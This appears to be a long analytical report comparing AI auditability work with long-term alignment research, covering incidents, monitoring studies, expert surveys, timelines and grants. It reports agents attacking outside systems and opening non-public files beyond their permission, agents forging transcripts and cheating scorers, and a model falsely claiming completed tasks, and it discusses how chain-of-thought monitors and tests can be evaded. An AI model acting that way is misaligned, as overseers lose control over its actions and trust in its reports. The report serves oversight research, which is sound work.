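In this incident, recording worked well enough to support two detailed investigations. Detection worked only in part, because tools flagged problems several times but nobody at OpenAI connected the signs until a week after the breach. Prevention failed after OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software that customers get could cut its tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. If that figure holds up, ordinary restrictions would have prevented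 more harm than a better log.

A second incident went unnoticed for longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The access could still be dated to a single day, so some record of it had survived.

Such delays will matter more as agents get faster. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one machine. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to realise that its own agents were involved.

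### Agents that tried to falsify their records

The agents at OpenAI worked hard to falsify their own transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved each task in the permitted way, but the scorer did not read them.

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts. In at least 20% of them, the agent expressed a clear interest in tampering. At least 96, or just over 7%, contained a false record of what a tool had done. Every forgery they found was a small trial and easy to spot, but they note that a more careful one would have been harder to find. Some agents also tried to change the original record afterwards, but the researchers saw none succeed.

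OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI did not count small trials. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task.

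A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. A better defence is a second record that the agent cannot access. Hugging Face's platform logs served this purpose in July. If an agent's transcript records a one-minute wait, but a server elsewhere logged a request from the agent during that minute, an investigator knows that one of the records is wrong.

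The agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected somebody to check them. This is awkward for supporters of auditing, because more auditing could lead to more tampering unless engineers first put the records out of the agents' reach. But the agents were trying to fool a program and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that a typical example of the worst cases was an agent that submitted a harmful software change under a misleading description.

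### Who reads a million messages?

The message board held about 1.2 million entries, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Three people could not read all of this in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in computing credit.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst, although it had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages, with mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They also think they could not have done the work in the time they had without it.

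Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor in such arrangements, and suggest treating an audit as a statistical estimate with its uncertainty stated. Suppose an AI reader clears 1,300 transcripts, and people reread 100 of them at random and find no violations. If 3% of the cleared transcripts contained a violation, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be about 95% confident that the true violation rate among the cleared transcripts is below 3%.

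That is useful for estimating how often agents break a rule. It protects much less against a rare disaster, because 3% of 1,300 is 39 transcripts and a single one might contain the plan for an attack. It also works only if a person can recognise a violation when reading the transcript.

How long logs remain useful depends partly on alignment. Engineers can probably keep recording what agents do however capable the agents become, since recording takes little computing power and can be done where the agents can't interfere. Reading the records is harder, because once there are too many for people to read, auditors need AI readers that report honestly, even about other copies of the same model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that staff may struggle to understand and check oversight done by AI.

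### Reading a model's reasoning

The chain of thought was the most revealing evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says its models were "highly explicit" in it about their attempts to deceive the scorer. One agent considered altering the evidence of its actions and then wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

Nobody was reading those thoughts at the time. OpenAI already had monitors for this purpose, but used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research tests. It has since extended them. When OpenAI reviewed the stored reasoning from earlier training runs with the attack in mind, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common as training went on.

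It is uncertain whether this evidence will remain available. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and government institutes, describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. It gives two reasons why this reasoning can reveal what the model is doing. First, a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token, so for a long chain of steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models often think aloud even when they don't have to.

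Monitoring is more reliable when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task. An agent planning an attack with dozens of dependent steps, for example, would find it hard to keep the whole plan out of its notes. But this applies only to tasks that are hard for the model in question. A stronger model may be able to work out internally what a weaker one had to write down, so a monitor could stop detecting a particular kind of harm even if no model ever tried to hide it. A harmful act that takes one simple step, such as adding a wrong address to an email, may never have required written reasoning.

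The position paper also lists ways developers could destroy the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. If training rewards only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift into shorthand that people can't read. Penalizing suspicious thoughts can also backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed that a model heavily penalized for such thoughts kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers might also adopt designs in which models reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked companies to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train models.

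In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor. The company had a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes the finding more credible. The finding covers only one model, and a monitor may still catch most of its misconduct. Even so, the change is in the direction the position paper warned about, and it came within 15 months of the warning.

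The July transcripts contain hints of the same problem. Wijk and colleagues found short passages of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text. The agent that wondered whether its thoughts were logged didn't know, but later models could easily find out, because they learn from public text and OpenAI has publicly announced that it monitors reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether that knowledge will change what models write.

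Of the three kinds of auditing, chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore the least likely to keep working. It needs no breakthrough to work today, but it relies on current models' readable reasoning, which developers did not set out to create and could lose through ordinary improvements. A company can slow the loss by choosing training methods that keep the reasoning readable, but this puts it at some disadvantage if a rival does not do the same.

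### Auditors who looked for a hidden objective

Auditors can combine several sources of evidence, which makes an audit less dependent on any one of them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this approach. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The resulting model aimed for high scores from reward models, and it also exploited errors from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

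Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used an interpretability method that breaks the model's internal activity into features a person can label. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

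The result supports the demand for deep access in audits of frontier developers, though it shows less about stronger systems. A single team's failure is weak evidence, and the researchers had put documents in the training data that described the errors the model exploited, so the auditors had something to find. In practice, a model might acquire an unwanted aim gradually from rewards that each looked harmless, and then no document would describe it.

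Auditing has proved difficult to automate. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the same puzzle to an AI agent. The agent found the hidden objective in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate attempts, the rate rose to about 42%. These figures, like the later results from Sheshadri and colleagues, suggest that an automated audit that finds no problems is only weak evidence that a model has none.

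Outside auditors also seldom work under the conditions in which the three teams succeeded. According to The Decoder, METR says that anyone investigating why agents misbehaved would need to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators at OpenAI could interview nine researchers and read the transcripts, but they could not question the research model that had led the attack. The scope they had agreed with the company also excluded how the model's behaviour arose in training. The audit could establish in detail what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but it left open where the tendency came from.

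### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness has a precedent in the Volkswagen scandal, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as an example of how a company can rig a benchmark. Software in the cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A language model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone programming it to.

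Models were already good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In the same year, Chaudhary and colleagues looked in 15 openly available models for an internal signal that separated tests from real use. They reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the signal was clearer in larger models.

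A model's ability to recognise tests can make training look more successful than it is. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers altered the reasoning to make a model more aware of being tested, and more frequent when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

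The agents in ExploitGym also knew that they were being tested, but this did not make them behave better. They read the published paper about the test, guessed wrongly how it would be scored, and attacked another company to learn more. Knowing that it is being tested can make a model behave either better or worse than it otherwise would, so an auditor can't correct for this by assuming that the model behaves somewhat worse outside the test.

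Auditors can respond to evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can look for evidence inside the model, which may be harder for the model to control than its answers, though interpretability tools have given uneven results so far. Or they can rely more on records of real use, which Vadlamani and colleagues recommend for other reasons, including that a system's users and input data change after release. Audits would then depend on good logs and on someone trustworthy to read them.

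### Two readings of the evidence

An optimist can argue that the failures of 2026 were mostly managerial. Staff received an alarm two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning existed, but nobody had connected them to these tests. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In the hidden-objective experiment, the team that failed was the one without access. A determined company or regulator could correct all of these problems without a scientific advance.

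DeBardeleben gives another reason for optimism about controls outside the model. In his view, the agents in July kept pursuing their objective after the barriers around them had failed, so he asks how a test came to have any power over systems outside it. Limits on an agent's authority and a separate monitor can work even if the agent is dishonest or poorly aligned, but only if the barriers contain it. The barriers failed to do so in July, and a more capable agent will presumably be better at finding weaknesses in them.

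On the pessimistic reading, investigators learned so much because these agents wrote their plans openly, directed their deception at a program and tested their forgeries in ways anyone could spot. A stronger model with a reason to deceive people might do none of this. GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor, models are getting better at recognising tests, and investigators rely on AI readers they can't fully trust. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

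The optimists better explain what went wrong in July, but the pessimists have better grounds for doubting that the same remedies will last. Still, the evidence does not suggest that all forms of auditing will fail together. Action logs kept outside an agent's reach should remain useful the longest, above all for establishing what happened and who was responsible. Chain-of-thought monitoring could decline within a few generations of models. Audits for hidden aims fall somewhere in between, and their usefulness depends heavily on access that companies do not yet routinely give. So it would be wrong to dismiss auditability work as a stopgap, or to rely on today's monitors to control much stronger systems.

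A fairer trial than OpenAI's replay of the July attack would have successive models carry out attacks that the monitor's designers had never seen, and would tell some of the models that a monitor reads their reasoning. If the monitor caught about the same share of attacks each time, without more false alarms, that would strongly support the optimists. If the share fell with each model, or fell sharply among the models told about the monitor, that would strongly support the pessimists.

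Researchers could also repeat the hidden-objective experiment on stronger models whose unwanted aims arose without planted documents. If teams with full access succeeded, that would suggest audits can keep working as models improve, provided companies grant such access. If those teams also failed, better access would not be enough, and auditors would have to wait for advances in interpretability or in eliciting what a model knows.

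The best way to tell whether evaluation awareness is distorting tests is to compare how often a model misbehaves in them with how often it misbehaves in logs of ordinary use. Similar rates would mean that tests are still informative. If the model behaved well in every test but much worse in ordinary use, testing would have lost much of its value, and good logs would be needed to discover this.

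## Which work pays off in the time available

An audit method that companies can use next year can be worth building even if it would fail on much stronger systems. A method for aligning those stronger systems is worth far less if researchers finish it after the systems arrive, even if it would work. The choice therefore depends on how much progress the same amount of money would buy in each field and how likely the results are to come in time.

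### What experts thought $10 million would buy

The broadest attempt to compare fields on tractability is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security research. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic harm. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, for a maximum score of 25.

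| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 | 32 |
| Continuous monitoring, threat detection and incident response | 3.86 | 3.71 | 14.33 | 7 | 33 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 | 39 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 | 54 |

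Monitoring AI agents ranked much higher than debate, eliciting latent knowledge or formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets a stated requirement). It was also among the five areas on which respondents agreed most closely. Theory of how neural networks learn, which Resolution wants to support, ranked 68th.

However, the survey does not show that all auditability work is a good use of money. The item on continuous monitoring scored 0.02 less than debate, and it concerns staff looking for intruders and disloyal employees on the computer systems that house a model. Auditing has no score because "auditing mechanisms" was one of 29 areas that too few people rated.

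Agent monitoring scored higher than eliciting latent knowledge mostly because respondents thought it was more tractable. If they had thought the two equally tractable, eliciting latent knowledge would have scored about 17.9, just outside the top ten, and the gap would have been 70% smaller.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts slow research at a disadvantage. A two-year grant for research on debate in 2018 would have ended at about the time researchers described obfuscated arguments, and a respondent looking for "significant, measurable advancements" might not have counted that finding as progress. The grant in the question is also small, at one-sixteenth the size of Resolution's own. O'Brien and colleagues include eliciting latent knowledge among the areas that are highly important but probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Its low score is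 a reason not to give it a small, short grant, but only a weak reason not to fund it at all.

The ranking is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting the new abilities that models gain as they grow. If two of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to sixth. The people who rated monitoring may not have rated eliciting latent knowledge, so part of the gap could exist because one group of specialists was more hopeful about its own subject. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous. Respondents rated only how far they agreed with each statement, so a score of 20 does not mean that the money would do twice as much good as it would in an area that scored 10.

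### Later rankings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on which risks are most severe, but does not identify which of those risks could be reduced at a reasonable cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drew on earlier attempts to set priorities but did not produce its own ranking.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score priorities for AI security, and seven other experts to judge how difficult each would be to carry out. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and formal verification ranked ninth. Neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. A risk management framework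 for agents, which includes continuous monitoring, ranked tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness.

Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and security tests to AI developers, and another co-author helped found a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. They disclose that they could profit if people followed their recommendations. That interest can hardly explain why audits are not on the cost-effectiveness list, but it is a reason for some caution about agent monitoring's good result. Neither list includes debate or eliciting latent knowledge, which fall outside security.

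Together, the two studies moderately support spending the next small grant on monitoring AI agents before funding formal verification. They give much less support to the idea that auditing whole companies is a cheap way to make progress.

### How the arrival date changes the choice

Neither study addresses when much more capable AI will arrive, and a hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a team could either build an audit tool in one year or produce an alignment result in six years. Both projects would cost the same and be certain to succeed, but each would be useful only if finished before such AI arrived.

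Someone who expects advanced AI soon might think the audit tool has a 90% chance of being ready before it arrives, and the alignment result only a 30% chance. The alignment result would then have to be worth 3 times as much as the tool (0.90 ÷ 0.30) for the two to have equal expected value. Someone who expects advanced AI later might put the chances at 98% and 80%, so the alignment result would have to be worth only about 1.2 times as much.

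A factor of three may matter little. If the alignment result could help prevent an AI takeover and the tool could only help investigate leaked emails, the alignment result might be worth thousands of times as much. Forecasts that little time is left do not by themselves show that auditability should come first.

The chance of success could matter more than timing. If the tool had an 80% chance of working and the alignment result had a 10% chance, both break-even factors would rise eightfold, to 24 and about 10. A low chance for the alignment result is a fair assumption, because Resolution itself identifies no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own.

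The calculation also ignores the tool's benefits before advanced AI arrives. Companies could use it on their agents from the first year, and the longer advanced AI took to arrive, the longer they would benefit. But the tool might stop working on the stronger systems that the alignment result is meant for.

The deadline is less definite than the example suggests. Companies would need time to adopt an alignment method, so a result that came a month before advanced AI might be too late. If governments or companies slowed development, slow research would have more time. The work might also take less than six years if AI systems could do part of it, which is most likely if advanced AI comes early.

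### What current forecasts imply

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts about future events, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. FRI set a high standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), requiring it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

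The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so at least a 60% chance that an alignment result finished in 2032 would be ready before AGI. Even if the audit tool were certain to be ready in time, it would be the better choice only if the alignment result were worth no more than about 1.7 times as much. But FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

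Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AI sooner. In July 2026, they forecast the first general AI system for October 2032, almost exactly when a six-year project begun in October 2026 would finish. That gives the alignment result about an even chance of being ready in time and a break-even factor of at most 2. They forecast "weakly general AI", a lower standard, for August 2028. If the danger begins with those systems, most six-year projects will probably finish too late.

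Even people known for predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon are very uncertain about when. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same chances for 2028 and 2165. Both think it could arrive before an audit tool started today has been in use for long, or could take more than a century.

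Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about which systems matter. For someone worried about the first agents that can break into other companies' computers, the deadline has already passed, while someone worried only about systems that outperform people at everything may have decades. Timing would count heavily against long projects only for someone nearly sure of an early date. With chances of 70% for the tool and 5% for the alignment result, for example, the alignment result would have to be 14 times as valuable as the tool to break even.

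### If no quick project can help

Some people argue that long projects can be the better choice even for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon. The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who holds this view and also believes that no available project can reduce the danger in the near term. Short projects are then useless by assumption. A long project will probably be too late, but it has some chance of helping. The same reasoning applies to recruiting researchers and building institutions that would take years to produce results.

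The argument is valid, but it assumes something the post's writer does not accept. A commenter replied that nobody could be confident that near-term approaches will fail, because hardly anyone has tried them. OpenAI's experiments after the July attack also suggest that ordinary restrictions can reduce some of the danger from present models, though they might do nothing about superintelligence.

A weaker version of the argument does not require certainty. Suppose the researcher thinks the audit tool has only a 10% chance of making any difference. In the example with chances of 90% and 30%, this lowers the break-even factor from 3 to 0.3, so the alignment result would be the better choice even if it were worth much less than a working tool. But someone this pessimistic about the tool may have equally good reasons to be pessimistic about the alignment result. If the result also had a 10% chance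 of working, the factor would return to 3. The argument therefore works only for someone who has more faith in long-term than near-term work, and they need other reasons for that faith.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

Another argument is that long projects can be useful even if people never finish them. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, also a forum post, suggests that future AI systems could take over the work. If human researchers have already defined a problem and made some progress on it, a company can direct its AI to continue that work. Otherwise, the company will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research is worth doing. The post applies this mainly to basic theory, since interpretability and AI control are more likely to have uses soon.

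In the case of debate, a company could give its agents the corrected theorem and the unsolved problem of true claims for which nobody has a stable argument. This would be much more useful than telling them to "solve alignment", because the agents would have a precise question and people could check any proof they produced.

A commenter on the post agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. The invented example can therefore assume that the alignment project is worth a tenth of its full value if advanced AI arrives before it is complete. With a 30% chance of full value and a 70% chance of a tenth, the project is worth 37% of its full value on average, and the break-even factor falls from 3 to about 2.4. If unfinished work were worth half as much as finished work, the factor would be about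 1.4. The argument can therefore make a real difference only if AI systems can use most of the unfinished work people leave them.

Commenters also disagreed about who would direct the AI researchers. One thought that company leaders would decide how to use their computing power, so theory they did not respect would get none. Another replied that no company has a lasting lead and that outside researchers can use public models for their own projects. Others doubted that companies would keep offering their best models to the public once the models became dangerous. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports this doubt. If access becomes restricted, theorists will need good relations with the companies.

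A theorist who expects a handover should also choose different work. Writing a lot of software makes little sense if AI will soon do it cheaply. Stating problems precisely, recording why earlier attempts failed, and finding ways to check an answer would be better. But several commenters doubted that the AI systems receiving the work would be trustworthy. One also warned that a flawed theory could mislead those systems, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will remain useful.

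### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what AI systems can do as researchers. It describes an experiment by Anthropic and its fellows programme on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The agents then shared their results and tried again. They never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept one further test secret from the agents and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics,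 general knowledge or following instructions.

The best method for each of the ten faults also raised the model's score on the secret test. Methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. The comparison favours the agents, because their best method came from about 150 scored attempts and the researchers had to submit their ideas untested. Even so, a company that wanted many reasonable ideas quickly would have good reason to use agents.

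Plans for automated alignment usually require a model to help align a more capable successor. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit for ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those faults, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

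The experiment gives mixed support to the argument for handing over unfinished research. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same published research, so this does not show that human work is unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. That was only one run, but 98% of the methods for flattery also built on an approach published in 2023. Agents seem to follow the research that people leave them, which means that they could also follow a bad idea for a long time.

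All ten faults had tests that showed which methods worked better. Chen and colleagues did not try scalable oversight or eliciting latent knowledge, where people have no reliable way to score the answer, and they warn that their results may not apply to such work. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents would have no way to measure their progress on a fault so new or rare that nobody had written a test for it. They would also make slower progress on a fault that appeared only after days of work, because each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes.

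The agents sometimes cheated even on these well-defined tasks. An AI monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts, including the chain of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by luck, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the program that approved methods. None of the 39 affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating because they had kept detailed records, though they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

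These results suggest that some alignment research can now be useful within days. When a good test exists for such work, its timeline is closer to that of the one-year audit tool than to that of the six-year alignment result.

### Research that nobody can score

The remaining alignment research may be much harder to hand over to AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing this research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe without intending to deceive them. All four co-authors, including Irving, were at the UK's AI Security Institute.

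One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help judge whether the next is safe. Nobody can test a possibly dangerous model by releasing it to see what harm it does, so the agents must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and decide how much it proves. People often misjudge such evidence, so training the agents on human approval would tend to leave in place the errors that reviewers miss.

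A company could also reach the wrong conclusion from research with no errors. Suppose a company initially thinks its next model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the odds would be 2 to 1 and the chance that the model is unsafe would be about 33%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same training.

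Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because agents can produce more papers than people have time to review and may make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Later experiments might expose such errors only when it is too late.

Their direct evidence comes from errors that people did catch. For instance, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that models can present failed work as successful, but it doesn't show how often AI research contains errors that reviewers would miss. The argument still gives a convincing reason not to assume that success on the ten measurable faults will carry over to debate or to judging whether a model is safe.

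If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a company needs a reliable way to supervise research done by AI before it hands this part of alignment over to AI, which could be well before superintelligence. The prospect of automated research would therefore make work on scalable oversight more urgent now. Existing versions of debate would probably not be enough. According to Bowkis and colleagues, none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumptions.

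Some useful experiments could begin immediately. One team could use an AI agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, also using AI, tried to find them. Researchers could also give agents the early records of a completed project that the agents had not seen in training, ask them to continue it, and compare their work with what the original team found. This would be possible only for projects with good logs.

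## Whether the two compete for money, staff and attention

Auditability work and alignment research both use money, computing power and people that could go to other work. Funders have to rank the two if a grant for logging agents' actions comes out of the budget for theoretical work on AI debate, but the ranking matters much less if the money would otherwise have gone to malaria nets or to making a chatbot faster.

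### What the grants show

The biggest recent grant went to alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder backed by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

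The same funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work closer to auditing. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It had earlier given Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months under the name Open Philanthropy, which it used until November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) also offered about $40 million for technical projects.

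Evaluation has attracted other donors. In October 2024 RAND, a policy research institute, announced about $38 million for a joint project with METR to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release (RAND, 2024). The money came through the Audacious Project, whose donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR then raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

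| Recipient or programme | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and METR | October 2024 | About $38 million | Tests for dangerous abilities | RAND |
| Open Philanthropy's call | Early 2025 | About $40 million planned | Projects in 21 technical areas | Open Philanthropy |
| AVERI | By January 2026 | $7.5 million of $13 million sought | Promoting outside audits | The Decoder |
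| The Alignment Project | February 2026 | £27 million | 60 projects on alignment and control | UK AI Security Institute |
| Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory and experiments | Resolution |
| METR | August 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | Evaluating models and their risks | CNBC |
| Redwood Research | Reported September 2026 | $36 million | Support for a group that studies AI control | Stan |

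Which side has received more money depends on small decisions about what to count. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution (£5.6 million in the Institute's announcement and $7.5 million in OpenAI's own). Together with Resolution's grant, that makes $196 million for alignment. RAND and METR's joint project, METR's later commitments and AVERI's donations total $116.5 million, so alignment seems to have received about 1.7 times as much. If Redwood's grant counts as auditability work, because control relies on monitoring, the ratio falls to 1.3. If Resolution also never receives the conditional $52 million, auditability work has slightly more.

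Open Philanthropy's call is even harder to classify. One of its 21 areas, control evaluations, tests whether AI models could conspire to get around the people supervising them, and Open Philanthropy especially welcomes such tests of debate. Another area studies whether signals inside a model can reveal harmful actions. The call also covers new ways to align superintelligence, but Open Philanthropy says it will set a high bar for those. Classifying the whole $40 million as "long-term alignment" would therefore include a lot of work on monitoring.

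METR's money also covers a mix of work. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three main lines of work (model capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) and plans to begin on alignment safety cases. The amounts in the table also cover different periods, and some are pledges while others may already have been spent. Most importantly, the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own staff and computing power, which could exceed all these grants combined.

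### Has either field lost money to the other?

The grants show that total funding is not fixed. METR raised money in 2026 at about ten times its 2024 rate, in the same months that Resolution received its grant. METR had said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three lines of work, or $15 million total, and it went on to raise almost five times that in commitments. It is hard to argue that funding for alignment theory left METR short of money.

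Two budgets can still compete while both are growing. Without Resolution's grant, Coefficient Giving might have given Redwood $50 million instead of $36 million, though nobody outside the organisation can know. The money might equally have gone to causes outside AI safety. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, including malaria and clean water. If extra money for alignment comes out of the global health budget, it doesn't reduce funding for auditors.

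Competition is easier to see among small applicants. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60. It judged feasibility and team quality as well as relevance, so it would have rejected some applications even with unlimited money. Still, 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were not funded, and choosing a project on alignment theory may well have meant rejecting one on AI control.

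The largest grants are limited by a shortage of organisations ready to use them. Resolution says it took six weeks to get from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant, and it describes the challenge for non-profits as turning additional capital into progress on safety. A university group that the Alignment Project turned down may still be short of money, because a funder with few staff may find it easier to give $160 million to one organisation than $500,000 to each of 320.

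### Money that only auditors can earn

Auditors can also sell their services, while theoretical alignment research, such as proving theorems about debate, has no customers. Brundage told The Decoder that large businesses might demand an audit before they use a model for critical work. Insurers could require an independent evaluation of an AI system before they cover its developer or companies that depend heavily on it. The AI Underwriting Company, a firm connected with insurance, was one of AVERI's early donors.

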